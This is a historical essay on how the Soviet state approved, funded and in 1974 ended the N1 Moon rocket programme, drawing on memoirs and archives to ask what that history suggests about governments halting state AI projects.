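# The Cancellation of the Soviet N1 Moon Rocket and the Buran Shuttle, and What It Suggests About Halting State AI Projects

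## How the Soviet state approved and stopped space programmes

The N1 was a heavy rocket that the Soviet Union built in the 1960s to land a cosmonaut on the Moon. Engineers launched it four times between 1969 and 1972, and every launch failed. Work on it stopped in 1974, when the government could still enforce its orders. The country's next very large launcher was Energia-Buran, a reusable system that paired a new heavy rocket, Energia, with Buran, a winged orbiter resembling the American Space Shuttle. Buran flew once, without a crew, in November 1988, then lost its funding and sponsors as the Soviet state broke up.

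Concentrated power could make a large programme easier or harder to stop. Which is true matters to anyone who hopes that governments might halt a dangerous state AI project, meaning AI development that a government funds, owns or directs. Some of those projects may be in one-party states, above all China. People can easily assume that such a state could end a project with a single order, or that it never would. Soviet rocketry is a good case for checking both assumptions, because after 1989 the engineers wrote memoirs and archivists began to declassify the decrees.

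### Who had a say

The Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, made the country's main decisions. (It was called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966.) The Central Committee, the Party's larger governing body, had secretaries and staff who supervised each branch of the economy, and the secretary for the defence industry was the one who mattered most for rockets. Dmitry Ustinov, a former armaments minister, held that post from 1965 until he became minister of defence in 1976, so he was in office both when the N1 was ended and when Buran was approved.

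On the government side, the Council of Ministers worked through the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials). The government created it in December 1957, two months after Sputnik, to coordinate weapons work across the ministries. The historian Asif Siddiqi, whose study of the N1 is *Fighting Each Other* (2014), describes the VPK's leaders as missile-industry veterans who were on good terms with the rocket designers and had almost no basis for judging a space proposal. The ministries ranked below the VPK. From 1965 the Ministry of General Machine Building ran the missile and space industry, while other ministries supplied it with products such as electronics.

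The Academy of Sciences had a smaller role in the space programme than its public image suggested, and it was hardly involved in Sputnik or Yuri Gagarin's flight. Its influence came through the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, its president from 1961, who chaired review commissions whenever the Party leader wanted a dispute between designers settled.

The armed forces were the customer for the space programmes. They paid for most of the work and operated the launch sites, but had little interest in the Moon. In January 1965 Marshal Rodion Malinovsky, the minister of defence, told Air Force officials that the country could not afford giant launchers or lunar flights and would not pursue them, but the N1 programme continued for another nine years.

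The design bureaus came last. These were state organisations that designed rockets, spacecraft or engines, and each had a chief designer who was personally responsible for the result. William Barry traces this practice to Stalin in his Oxford thesis, *The Missile Design Bureaux and Soviet Manned Space Policy* (1996). Sergei Korolev, who had launched Sputnik, led the bureau that built the N1. Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomey ran rival rocket bureaus, and Valentin Glushko made most of the country's large rocket engines.

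Chief designers could initiate projects as well as respond to orders. By Barry's account, a weapons project could begin with a formal requirement from the military, an unsolicited proposal from a designer, or a private agreement between the two that made the requirement match the proposal. Such agreements were useful because a project the military had asked for brought the ministry extra resources, whereas the ministry might have to fund a designer's speculative idea from what it already had. Korolev therefore filled his early N1 papers with orbital battle stations and satellite-hunting missions that the military had not requested.

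### The ladder of documents

A major programme needed a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. The Party Presidium passed the draft of a decree on human spaceflight on 11 October 1960. The decree, issued that month, made one state committee responsible for a manufacturing schedule for the Vostok spacecraft and required the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) to approve it (CPSU Central Committee and USSR Council of Ministers, 1960). The leaders set the goal and left the timetable to officials one and two levels below them.

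The Soviet leadership decided to attempt a lunar landing, but the people who stood to benefit drafted the decree. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) reconstructs the decree's last weeks from a copy in a Moscow archive. On 17 July 1964 Korolev spent an hour and ten minutes with the Party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who agreed to the landing in person. Korolev and the industry's managers then wrote the decree themselves, along with a cover letter, an appendix listing fourteen projects, and a funding estimate. Seven men made the request: four industrial managers, Keldysh, and Korolev and Chelomey, whose bureaus would receive the lunar work. The joint decree followed on 3 August.

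The VPK decision ranked below the joint decree, followed by the ministry order and then the enterprise order, which the head of a bureau or factory signed. Each applied only within its issuer's authority.

| Document | Issued by | What it could start | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint decree | Central Committee and Council of Ministers, with Politburo approval | A major programme, with its lead organisations and target dates | The whole programme, in every ministry |
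| VPK decision | Military-Industrial Commission | Schedules and shared work under an existing decree | Joint work by several ministries; it could also reset their deadlines |
| Ministry order | The minister | Tasks for the ministry's own bureaus and factories | Those same tasks, but nothing in another ministry |
| Enterprise order | Head of a bureau or factory | Work by its own staff | That work only; suppliers kept their assignments |

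Lower-level documents could change substantially without any amendment to the decree above them. In November 1964 a VPK decision replaced the launch schedule that the August joint decree had set for the Mars and Venus probes.

The order of approvals mattered less for stopping a programme than for starting one. On 21 May 1974, a few weeks after Ustinov had gathered a small group to decide the N1's fate, a government decree put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau. On 24 June Glushko signed an enterprise order ending the bureau's work on the rocket. No ministry order or VPK decision followed to confirm it. Boris Chertok, one of the bureau's senior engineers, remembers VPK officials being outraged that Glushko had acted before they did (Chertok (2011), in *Rockets and People*). He also remembers that nobody hurried to issue the missing documents, because someone would have had to state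 a reason, write off five billion roubles, and perhaps name who was to blame.

### Two expectations about stopping

One argument that the Soviet state could stop things easily is that few people had to agree. Political scientists, following George Tsebelis, use the term veto player for a person or body whose consent is needed to change the status quo. The more veto players a system has, and the further apart their preferences are, the harder change becomes. An American law ordinarily needs the consent of the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, so a programme with strong supporters in just one chamber can survive for years. On paper, the Soviet Union had a single veto player, the Politburo. No court or opposition party could hold up its decisions, and no newspaper could campaign against them. The theory therefore predicts sudden starts and stops.

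The speed of Soviet approvals fits that prediction. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1983) reported that the VPK could get a weapons decision coordinated and approved in two to six months, while a civilian customer might spend two to four years on a new product.

The opposite expectation rests on what happens once a project has funding. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, coined the term "soft budget constraint" in the 1970s for the expectation that the state will cover an organisation's losses. For example, the manager of a loss-making state factory has seen the ministry rescue other factories with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, and expects the same. The manager therefore neither cuts costs nor closes the failing line, and the next plan is just as optimistic as the last. The constraint is softer the more confident the manager is of a rescue.

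In *The soft budget constraint*, Kornai (2014) objected to readers who apply the idea only to loss-making socialist firms, and it seems fair to extend it to Soviet design bureaus. Their only customer was the state, and by Siddiqi's account their chief designers wildly exaggerated what a system could do and how soon it would be ready, because a new project guaranteed continued funding.

Sergei Guriev, an economist writing on present-day state capitalism, argues that officials who supervise a failing state company keep it afloat and gamble on a recovery because closing or selling it means recognising a loss that counts as their own failure (Guriev, in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*). He is explaining why governments fail to privatise state-owned companies, so applying his argument to a Moon rocket is an analogy. It is a close one, because the officials in Chertok's story were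 willing to see the N1 stop but unwilling to sign for the five billion roubles.

The way Soviet planners allocated capacity also made programmes hard to stop. They assigned it factory by factory and mostly adjusted it at the margin through new investment and staffing, so over the years a plant and its workforce became tied to one kind of product. The CIA analysts called this momentum and judged it difficult to reverse, though they were outsiders studying weapons that the military wanted. A programme that its customer disliked should have had less momentum.

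Patrons, senior officials who protected a project and its leader inside the state, make it harder to count the veto players. Yangel's bureau was in Dnepropetrovsk, where Leonid Brezhnev, Party leader from 1964, had once been regional secretary. According to *Fighting Each Other*, the VPK often approved several proposals for the same requirement because its officials feared offending a designer's patron. When Yangel and Chelomey fought over the next generation of intercontinental missiles in the late 1960s, Brezhnev could not choose between them and funded both.

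An informal veto of this kind could keep a project going but rarely prevented one from starting, since the easiest way to avoid a quarrel was to approve everyone's projects. Some powerful actors had no such veto. The minister of defence, for example, opposed the Moon rocket but could not end it.

### Graham, Siddiqi and Barry

Historians disagree about which expectation better describes the Soviet Union. Loren Graham, a leading American historian of Soviet science, characterised Soviet science by "its bigness and high degree of government centralization". He described a system dominated by powerful leaders that valued quantity over quality, seniority over creativity and orthodoxy over freedom. If he is right, a programme ends when the people at the top lose interest.

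Siddiqi finds those traits only in parts of the N1 programme. More often he finds competition, technical risk-taking and open discord among the specialists. After quarrelling with Korolev over propellants, Glushko refused to build the rocket's engines, and even Khrushchev could not change his mind. While more than 500 organisations were working on the N1, a government decree gave Chelomey and Glushko money for a rival Moon rocket, an idea that survived until 1968. Siddiqi thinks that earlier writers generalised from the atomic bomb project, which he regards as the exception. It had almost limitless resources, no competitors for its first decade and close supervision by the security services.

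Graham was describing Soviet science as a whole, and evidence from one rocket programme can't refute a claim that broad. But Siddiqi provides strong evidence for the narrower point that matters here, that the Party and government did not control what their chief designers proposed or stop them from undermining one another.

Barry's thesis departs from both. He accepts that Korolev played a central part in founding the crewed space programme, but argues that the leadership systematically restricted the designers' influence after 1960. He concludes that a handful of Party leaders controlled crewed spaceflight for their own political ends throughout that decade. In 1966 the VPK required designers to circulate a detailed technical justification before they took any new weapons proposal to the top leaders, which seems to support his argument. Siddiqi, however, cites the same rule as a sign of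 how strong the designers had become, and either reading is possible.

The programmes that ended in the 1960s tend to support Barry's view. Chelomey had won contracts quickly under Khrushchev, whose son worked for Chelomey as a senior engineer. Khrushchev fell in October 1964. Chelomey's planned lunar orbiter was soon dropped from the programme, and a year later a design by Korolev replaced his spacecraft for flying a cosmonaut around the Moon. This suggests that a designer could have real power, but that it depended on a political patron and could disappear when the patron fell. However, this is only one designer's case, and Barry's study stops in 1970, before either the N1 or Buran ended.

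If Barry is right, someone who wanted to stop a programme had only to persuade a few leaders or outlast them. If Siddiqi is right, the difficulty began once the leaders had decided, because the bureaus, suppliers and protectors would keep fighting for the work.

### Four kinds of ending

In *A secret uncovered*, Siddiqi writes that the N1 was cancelled in 1974, but in *Fighting Each Other* he writes that it was suspended that year. Both words are defensible, but the difference is important.

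Cancelling a programme withdraws its authority, while suspending it halts the work but leaves the authority in place. Cancelling a large Soviet programme required a joint decree, which put the losses on record and released the suppliers from their tasks. When a programme is only suspended, the rockets remain in storage and the staff remain available, so work can easily restart, at least for a while. The N1 was suspended through the summer of 1974, and engineers still hoped that work would resume.

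A government can also reduce or stop a programme's funding while the decree remains in force and the director keeps the title. Nobody has to sign anything or admit an error, which makes this attractive to the kind of official Guriev describes. The same thing can happen unintentionally, when the treasury is empty.

Redirecting a programme keeps its people and factories at work but changes what they work on. After its lunar efforts failed, the Soviet leadership turned the crewed programme towards space stations in Earth orbit, and a joint decree formalised the change in February 1970. The engineers kept their jobs and their bureau kept its standing, so redirecting meets less resistance than the other three. It also preserves the team's skills, so the state can still restart the stopped project later.

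## The N1 moon rocket and its four failures, 1960–1973

Korolev won approval for the N1 four years before the leadership settled what it was for. In June 1960 a joint decree told his bureau to develop a launcher that could put 60 to 80 tonnes into Earth orbit, mainly to carry a heavy interplanetary ship. His 29-volume draft plan of May 1962 listed a Moon landing as one item alongside weather satellites, military stations and research bases on Mars. Chertok, who signed the plan with Korolev's other deputies, later recalled that Khrushchev was the only senior state leader with any enthusiasm for interplanetary expeditions.

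The armed forces had no planned use for the N1. In September 1960 Major General Aleksandr Mrykin, a senior procurement officer in the missile forces, asked what military use a 75-tonne spaceship would have. Several decrees instructed the military to propose uses for the N1, but according to *Fighting Each Other* the responsible department never did.

Khrushchev also wavered. In April 1962 he signed a decree that limited the N1 to a draft design and a cost estimate and ordered a rival heavy rocket, the R-56, from Yangel. On 24 September another decree restored the N1 and demanded a first flight in 1965. Vladimir Barmin, who was designing the launch complex, told Korolev that he was entitled to hand over the pad as late as 31 December of that year, which would leave "zero point zero seconds" to prepare and launch the rocket, but Korolev did not ask for a later date.

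### The propellant dispute of 1962

In July 1962, between those two decrees, a commission under Keldysh spent two weeks examining the N1's design on Khrushchev's orders. The hardest question it faced was which propellants the engines should use.

A rocket carries a fuel and an oxidiser, the substance that lets the fuel burn without air. Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen, the pair that had powered his R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik. Glushko had built the R-7's engines but had since turned against both liquids. He proposed UDMH, a hydrazine fuel, with nitrogen tetroxide as the oxidiser. Liquid oxygen boils at −183 °C, so crews could not leave it in a rocket's tanks for long, and early versions of the R-7 took up to 20 hours to prepare. Glushko's pair stays liquid near room temperature, so a missile can stand fuelled and ready. The missile forces wanted that, and Glushko hoped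 to supply one family of engines for both their missiles and the N1.

Korolev had the better case on efficiency. Oxygen and kerosene had a clearly higher specific impulse, the push an engine gets from each unit of propellant, than the propellants Glushko favored. Glushko replied that the insulation needed to keep the oxygen cold would add weight. When Korolev's engineers showed that their rocket still lifted more, Glushko blamed the design of the N1.

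On cost, the two men produced different prices for the same liquids. Korolev's were higher because he added overheads.

| Roubles per tonne | Glushko's figure | Korolev's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid oxygen | 41 | 110.2 |
| Kerosene | 39 | 79.6 |
| Nitrogen tetroxide | 55 | 181.4 |
| UDMH | 1,800 | 2,142.6 |

Even Glushko conceded that oxygen and kerosene were eight times cheaper, not counting the equipment for keeping the oxygen super-cooled. Korolev answered that engineers had already developed that equipment for the R-9 missile.

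The arguments on safety were more evenly balanced. Glushko's propellants were highly toxic. In 1960 the R-16, a missile that used storable propellants, had exploded on its pad and killed nearly 90 people, many of them through exposure to the propellants. Glushko maintained that nobody had been poisoned where crews followed the launch-site rules. He also argued that a leak of oxygen alone was dangerous, whereas his propellants could explode only if both leaked.

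Glushko's case was strongest on the engines. His propellants ignite on contact, which makes it simpler to start 24 engines together. Large oxygen engines also tended to develop violent pressure oscillations, and in the early 1950s he had watched one model after another blow up on the test stand. Korolev proposed a new type of engine, now called staged combustion. An ordinary engine of the time burned some propellant to drive its pumps and threw the exhaust away. A staged-combustion engine feeds that gas into the main chamber and burns it again, which raises efficiency and, Korolev's engineers argued, avoids the oscillations. But they had built only small staged-combustion engines, and American engineers had avoided the design as too difficult.

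The commission voted unanimously for oxygen and kerosene and accepted Korolev's cost figures. Glushko refused to build the engines, so the work went to Nikolai Kuznetsov. His bureau in Kuibyshev made aircraft engines, including those of the Tu-95 bomber, but had never flown a rocket engine.

The commission was probably right about the propellants, since Glushko himself later built oxygen-kerosene engines for Energia. But the decision left the N1 with Kuznetsov, an inexperienced engine maker with few places to test. Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the country's main test site, and the facilities for Kuznetsov's engines became available late. Siddiqi's conclusion that the choice doomed the project is a little too strong, because at least one of the four failures had nothing to do with Kuznetsov's pumps or combustion chambers.

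Siddiqi gives three reasons why a designer could turn down work the state wanted. First, Sputnik had given the chief designers enough standing to intimidate officials by claiming the leader's personal support. Glushko, for example, wrote to Korolev that Khrushchev had repeatedly instructed him to develop powerful engines. Second, designers could appeal to American practice, because Soviet officials could not tell real American projects from journalists' guesses. In this dispute, Glushko cited the newer Titan missile, while Korolev asserted that 95 per cent of American engine work involved liquid oxygen. Third, the military paid Glushko for the engines of its new intercontinental missiles and would go on paying him whatever happened to the N1.

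The military's support was probably decisive, because it meant that punishing Glushko would have put the missile force at risk. Chertok and Konstantin Bushuyev, another of Korolev's deputies, used to discuss a similar problem on their evening walks. No engine designer was delivering the hydrogen engines that the N1's upper stages needed. They decided that Stalin would have got them by combining fear with unlimited resources, whereas Khrushchev's government used less fear and provided fewer resources.

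### The landing decision and the extra engines

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, and the Soviet government took three years to respond. The Soviet Union was ahead in space at the time, and neither Korolev nor Ustinov thought the Americans were serious until news reports about the Apollo programme accumulated in 1963. The leadership also had to pay for missiles, housing and farming. In spring 1964 Korolev was still complaining that the Ministry of Defence had practically stopped funding construction at the launch site, and that the minister responsible for radio electronics wanted to postpone the N1 for a couple of years.

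On 28 May 1964 an American Saturn I rocket put a test model of the Apollo spacecraft into orbit. Soviet officials read about it in a confidential news digest. Korolev and Keldysh, backed by Ustinov, asked Khrushchev whether the country was going to the Moon, and he told them not to let the Americans have the Moon. The decree of 3 August set a landing for 1967–68, which gave the designers three to four years, compared with the more than eight Kennedy had given his engineers.

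The budget was as unrealistic as the schedule. The estimate Siddiqi found with the decree allowed 700 million roubles for the N1 and its lunar spacecraft between 1965 and 1970. Actual spending in 1966–70 came to about 1.58 billion, and the total had reached 2.4 billion by January 1973. Some of the underestimate was deliberate. Chertok recalls officials warning the designers not to frighten the Politburo with a request for many billions. Georgy Pashkov, a senior VPK official, advised them to start building at least four rockets a year and bring in every organisation they needed, because there was "hardly anyone who would decide to shut down a project of that scale". He said the money would be found. Pashkov's plan relied on what Kornai calls a soft budget constraint. He expected the state to cover the overrun, and he wanted the programme to be large enough that it would have to.

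The decision also changed the rocket. Korolev's designers had planned to launch three N1s and assemble a 200-tonne ship in orbit, with a smaller rocket bringing up the crew. Korolev gave up this plan in 1964 because critics would always compare it with the Americans' single launch. But one N1 with 24 first-stage engines could lift only 75 tonnes. The designers therefore mounted six more engines inside the ring of 24 and, with other changes, raised the payload to about 93 tonnes.

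It was still barely enough. The spacecraft could carry two cosmonauts, but only one would land, and he would have to spacewalk from one vehicle to the other. In December 1964 Korolev came to Chertok's office and asked him to "give back" 800 kilograms from the control systems, which were already more than 500 kilograms over their limit. Chertok had privately recommended to Bushuyev a two-launch plan that might have reached the Moon two or three years after the Americans, but with five or six people. Bushuyev refused to study it without Korolev's knowledge.

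### The first stage that nobody test-fired

The N1's first stage was too large to travel by rail, ship or air, so workers welded and assembled it in a new factory at the launch site in Kazakhstan. Firing all its engines together in a ground test would have required either a test rig at the launch site or a second factory beside the existing test institute near Zagorsk.

Korolev agreed to strike this rig from the September 1962 decree, over the objections of Leonid Voskresensky, his deputy for testing. Voskresensky estimated that the rig would cost 100 million roubles and take three to four years, so no firing could happen before 1968. Gleb Tabakov, who ran the Zagorsk institute, suggested using one of the two launch pads instead, but that also needed time and money. When Chertok raised the subject in December 1964, Korolev told him that they had no right to ask for the rig if they wanted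 the N1 built. Korolev understood the rig's value, but he could not ask for it because he had won approval for the N1 with an impossible date and a low price.

Engineers first fired the eight-engine second stage in June 1968, and they had fired the four-engine third stage three times by early 1969. For the first stage, however, they relied on tests of single engines. These tests were limited evidence because Kuznetsov's engine could not be reused after a test firing. The factory delivered engines in batches of six, an inspector chose two to fire, and if both passed, the other four went into a rocket untested. Each engine on the American Saturn V had fired three times before it flew.

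To protect the rocket from a faulty engine, Chertok's department developed an electronic monitoring system called KORD. Sensors on each of the 42 engines in the three stages measured the temperature of the gas leaving the turbine, the speed of the turbopump (the turbine-driven pump that forces propellant into the engine), the pressure in the combustion chamber, and pressure pulsations in the gas generator that drove the turbine. If a reading passed its limit, KORD signalled the control system to shut that engine down. On the first stage, the control system also shut down the engine directly opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket had enough spare thrust to lose two pairs of engines this way, even at lift-off.

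The monitoring system needed four to five hundredths of a second to act, but an oxygen pump could burn through and destroy its engine in less than one hundredth. Ivan Raikov, an engine specialist whom Korolev's bureau had sent to help Kuznetsov, told Chertok in 1967 that if the pump's rotor merely scraped its housing in pure oxygen, an explosion was guaranteed. Glushko, who sat on the commission that reviewed the engines that year, said that no monitoring system could heal "rotten engines". Glushko was hostile to the N1, but its own engineers largely agreed with him on this point.

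### Three launches, 1969–1971

Korolev died in January 1966, and his deputy Vasily Mishin took over his design bureau. On 9 February 1969 the State Commission, which had to clear each launch, met under Sergei Afanasyev, the minister of general machine building. General Aleksandr Kurushin, who commanded the launch site, objected that the N1 and its ground equipment still had too many faults. During a break Afanasyev and Mishin lobbied Kurushin's superior, and Kurushin dropped his objection. The onboard digital computer was so unreliable that engineers flew an analogue control system in its place.

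The first N1 lifted off on 21 February. Anatoly Zak's *The N1 Moon rocket*, on RussianSpaceWeb, puts the flight at 68.7 seconds, which fits Chertok's account of the engines cutting out in the 69th second. When small explosive charges opened the propellant valves, they sent an electrical pulse through the cables, which KORD misread as a racing pump. It shut down a healthy engine, No. 12, and the control system stopped the one opposite. Vibration then snapped two thin pipes that led to pressure sensors. Hot gas from one met kerosene from the other, and after 55 seconds the tail was on fire. The flames burned through cable insulation, current from the rocket's generator leaked into KORD's circuits, and KORD shut down the other 28 engines. The rocket came down 52 kilometres away and left the pad undamaged.

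Chertok headed the inquiry into KORD, his own department's system, because by custom people whose work was under suspicion investigated it themselves. His account therefore calls for caution, though he criticizes himself in it. He writes that firing the complete first stage with its real cables could have revealed much of this beforehand. Engineers separated the cables, added an asbestos blanket to the insulation around the engines, protected KORD's power supply and stopped the pulsation sensors from triggering shutdowns.

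Barmin, still worried, said at a meeting in late May that the same failure could have come 50 seconds earlier, directly above the pad. He wanted the engineers to block all engine shutdowns for the first 15 to 20 seconds, so that a faulty rocket would at least get clear of the pad. Chertok and the others promised to study the idea, and in return Barmin agreed not to raise it in front of the State Commission. The engineers had no time to make the change before the next launch.

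That launch, on 3 July 1969, failed at lift-off because of a turbopump fault, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its pad. Barmin's fear had come true within five weeks, although his remedy might not have saved a rocket that lost an engine to an explosion. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon on 20 July.

The third N1 lifted off from the other pad on 27 June 1971 and flew for 50.1 seconds. Soon after lift-off it began to roll about its long axis, and the small steering nozzles were too weak to stop it. Engineers spent much of the next 17 months making changes, which Zak lists in RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*. They replaced the nozzles with four movable steering engines, reshaped the base of the rocket, added a freon fire-extinguishing system and installed the digital computer that the 1969 rockets had lacked.

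### Why three failures did not end it

By the summer of 1971 the N1 had failed three times, and three American crews had walked on the Moon. The programme continued partly because the officials who knew its true state could not safely say so.

In December 1966 Ustinov had asked Yuri Mozzhorin, director of the space industry's main research institute, for an objective report. Mozzhorin told a meeting at the Central Committee that a landing in 1968 was impossible, that flight tests could not start before 1969 even with full funding, and that the N1 needed extra money equal to five times the cost of all the other space programmes. Ustinov and Keldysh were outraged, and the minister promised to "get to the bottom of" Mozzhorin's attitude. Sergei Okhapkin, standing in for Mishin, assured Ustinov that the bureau would meet its deadlines if it had help. Chertok believes the outrage of Ustinov and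 Keldysh was partly an act, since both knew the figures were plausible, but Ustinov would have had to explain them to the Politburo.

Keldysh made a similar argument himself at a meeting in January 1969, a few weeks before the first launch. He suggested moving the landing to 1972 and asked whether Mars might be a better goal. Ivan Serbin, who headed the Central Committee's defence-industry department, demanded to know who had given him the right to cancel dates the Central Committee had signed. Georgy Tyulin, a senior official in the rocket ministry, said they were "doomed to continue", and the meeting ended without a decision.

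Keldysh's suggestion also shows how the programme could survive an American landing. He wanted to keep the N1 and use it to send a robotic craft to Mars in 1973 and a crew in 1975. Engineers were also planning hydrogen-fuelled upper stages for an expedition that would land three cosmonauts on the Moon using two launches. The N1 had been approved before it had a mission, so it could continue without the one it was later given. Because the government had never announced its lunar goal, Apollo 11 did not force it to admit defeat.

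Marshal Andrei Grechko, who became minister of defence in 1967, refused an appeal for help, saying he would give neither people nor money and opposed flights to the Moon. His ministry could not end a project that the Central Committee had ordered, but it could withhold resources. Chertok attributes much of the delay at the launch site to the ministry's reluctance to pay, and Korolev cited this delay as one argument against building a test rig there.

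Chelomey's projects show that the state could cancel programs. On 30 October 1964, about two weeks after Khrushchev fell, a letter in the Central Committee called for an end to Chelomey's UR-200 missile, which had already flown. Officials reviewed his projects in December and formally cancelled several, including the satellites that the UR-200 was to launch. A commission under Keldysh spared his larger rocket, the UR-500, which became the successful Proton. In October 1965, Korolev's spacecraft replaced Chelomey's for the planned flight around the Moon. It flew 12 times between 1967 and 1970 but never carried a crew, because officials did not consider it safe enough.

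But Chelomey's Moon rocket, the UR-700, is a counterexample. It would have added a new first stage, with Glushko's engines and toxic propellants, beneath the three stages of the Proton, and lifted up to 140 tonnes. Siddiqi writes that the state dropped it in 1968. But Chertok remembers a colleague telephoning in the spring of 1969, indignant that Chelomey was proposing it again. Tyulin explained that the minister wanted another design, even if only a draft, in case the N1 failed. Both accounts may be right if the funding had ended but the drawings were still circulating.

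A ready substitute would have made it easier to give up the N1, but the UR-700 existed only on paper. Its propellants were also a serious drawback. Chertok later asked Chelomey what would have happened if a UR-700 had crashed near the pad, as an N1 did in July 1969, and suggested that the propellants would have left a dead zone there for 15 to 20 years. Chelomey thought people exaggerated the danger.

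Timing partly explains why the N1 outlasted Chelomey's cancelled projects. The new leadership moved against Chelomey in the first weeks after he lost his patron, when his Moon projects were young. By Chertok's count, nearly 2,000 enterprises and organisations were involved in the lunar landing programme by the late 1960s. Each N1 failure also had a cause that engineers could identify and fix, so they could argue that the next rocket would be better.

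### The fourth launch and the dispute over its cause

The fourth N1 was meant to send an uncrewed spacecraft into lunar orbit and return its capsule to the Indian Ocean. In August 1972, during preparations, Mishin went into hospital. Okhapkin took over and then had a stroke, which left Chertok in charge. During tests on the pad, Mrykin, the general who had questioned the rocket's purpose in 1960, reported 17 faults in the flight-control equipment and more than 100 in the telemetry. He doubted that the work should continue on the pad. The engineers replaced many of the instruments and continued.

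The fourth N1 lifted off on 23 November 1972 and flew higher and farther than the first three. At 94.5 seconds the six central engines shut down as planned, to reduce the load on the structure. The tail exploded at about 107 seconds, when the other 24 engines had seven seconds left to run before the second stage was due to take over. The escape system pulled the capsule clear, and it landed softly.

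Investigators traced the explosion to engine No. 4 by comparing when each engine stopped sending data. The failure had spread to the far side of the rocket, about 14 metres away, in three hundredths of a second. Raikov told Chertok the day after the launch that the engine's oxygen pump had blown up, the kind of accident he had described in 1967.

Kuznetsov disagreed, arguing that stopping six engines at once, with a combined thrust of 900 tonnes, had sent a shock through the propellant pipes that broke them and caused the engine to explode. The State Commission rejected this in July 1973 and blamed a burn-through in the pump. The evidence that the explosion began at engine No. 4 is strong, because other engines were still working normally when its readings stopped. The commission was less sure why the pump had failed. It suggested a broken bearing, an unbalanced rotor or a disintegrating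 shaft, but called all of these presumptive. It also ordered a gentler shutdown sequence and welded pipe joints for the next rocket, both of which addressed Kuznetsov's complaint.

Institutional loyalties probably deepened the dispute. Kuznetsov came from the aviation industry, as did Levin, a specialist from an aviation research institute who also dissented, while most of the N1's other developers belonged to Afanasyev's ministry. Kuznetsov wanted the investigators to finish examining the wreckage, since search teams had recovered some of it only that May and June. On 2 July he walked out before the commission discussed the cause, and according to RussianSpaceWeb he apparently never signed its findings. The commission put off discussing a work plan for the fifth rocket because he had left and because his engines were still arriving late and with serious problems.

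## The decision to end the N1 in 1974

While the investigators argued about the fourth launch, engineers at Mishin's bureau, TsKBEM, were already building the fifth rocket, No. 8L. Mishin planned to send it and No. 9L to the Moon without crews and then to land a cosmonaut with No. 10L or No. 11L. Lunar spending, however, rose for the last time around 1970 and then fell slowly and steadily until 1974, according to Charles Vick, an American analyst of the Soviet space programme, in an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). After the last Apollo landing, in December 1972, the leadership gave no money to the larger expedition planned to follow the first Soviet landing, although Mishin kept his engineers working on it.

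### Mishin's position weakens

Ustinov was the nearest thing the N1 had to a patron. According to Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history published by NASA, he favoured Mishin and Yangel. Grechko, the minister of defence, backed Afanasyev, the minister of general machine building, who helped to keep Chelomey's projects alive. In 1972 Mishin agreed with Chelomey, whom Ustinov disliked, to hand over the small Salyut space stations after one more generation of them had flown. Mishin's own bureau would concentrate on a giant station that the N1 would launch. Ustinov wanted the small stations, and he was still complaining about the plan in August 1974, three months after Mishin had gone.

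The agreement also split the bureau. In 1973 five senior engineers, including Chertok and Bushuyev, wrote to the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers asking them to dismiss Mishin. Ustinov had approved the letter in advance. Four of the five had helped propose the station programme in 1969 and thought it more manageable than the Moon programme. Ustinov visited the bureau but left Mishin in his post. The official company historians say he kept Mishin in return for a second docking port on a future station, but Mishin's own records show that he already wanted the second port, so that account is doubtful.

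Much of what historians know about 1974 comes from Chertok. He writes as a defender of the N1, but he had signed a request that the government remove the rocket's most committed advocate.

In late March 1974 Mishin and Kuznetsov sent Brezhnev a memorandum that described the giant station, proposed ways to overtake the Americans in space, and gave a new explanation of the fourth failure. The State Commission had blamed an engine. Mishin and Kuznetsov also blamed vibration from the shutdown of the six central engines, and engines that were near the end of their working lives. Mishin had agreed to share the blame so that Kuznetsov would look better. To prevent a repeat, they proposed throttling down the central engines before switching them off.

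Brezhnev passed the memorandum to Ustinov, who sent it to the ministries. Specialists in the aviation ministry called the remedy unfounded, because nobody had done enough dynamic testing to predict how the rocket would respond. Ustinov then consulted several chief designers. Glushko told him that the N1 would fail whatever engines it used, because its first stage had too many, and proposed a new family of rockets with fewer, much larger engines.

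Siddiqi calls the memorandum the last nail in the coffin. Contradicting an official finding in a letter asking for more support was certainly a blunder. But the memorandum probably mattered most because it raised the N1 with Brezhnev, which forced officials who had avoided the question for two years to give him an answer.

### Ustinov's meeting in early May

Early in May, Ustinov called eight people to his office. They were Leonid Smirnov, the chairman of the VPK, and his deputy Boris Komissarov; Afanasyev and Tyulin from the rocket ministry; Serbin from the Central Committee's defence-industry department; Keldysh from the Academy of Sciences; Mozzhorin from the rocket industry's main research institute; and Pyotr Dementyev, the minister of aviation industry, who was responsible for Kuznetsov's bureau. Ustinov opened the meeting by saying, "It's time to tell the Politburo the truth!"

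He had not invited anyone who was building the N1. Chertok, who was not there either, inferred a reason for each absence. The leaders had already settled Mishin's fate, and everybody could guess what Kuznetsov would say. Nikolai Pilyugin, who made the rocket's control system, was closer to Ustinov than any other chief designer, but he might have spoken out of turn and spoiled the unanimity. Chertok's inference about Pilyugin is easy to believe, because when Glushko sounded him out a few days later, Pilyugin said he saw no reason to halt a project involving thousands of organisations.

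Keldysh argued for ending the N1. He had no serious scientific programme that would justify the cost of so powerful a rocket, and he said that scientists were less interested in the Moon than before. A Mars mission would first require a reusable transport system and a large station in Earth orbit. The others agreed, including Afanasyev and Dementyev, who would have to find new work for tens of thousands of people.

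Mozzhorin alone objected. He wanted to launch No. 8L because it had new engines and a good flight would test the second and third stages as well as the first. He added that the Americans were giving up the Saturn V, so the N1 would soon be the only rocket of its class. Ustinov asked whether he could guarantee success. Mozzhorin replied that only an insurance policy gives full guarantees, and Komissarov lost his temper and questioned whether he was fit to run his institute. Ustinov closed by asking for a well-argued draft of a joint decree.

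The next morning Afanasyev telephoned Mozzhorin, who said he was waiting to hear when he would lose his job. "You were great!" the minister told him. "You said the right thing."

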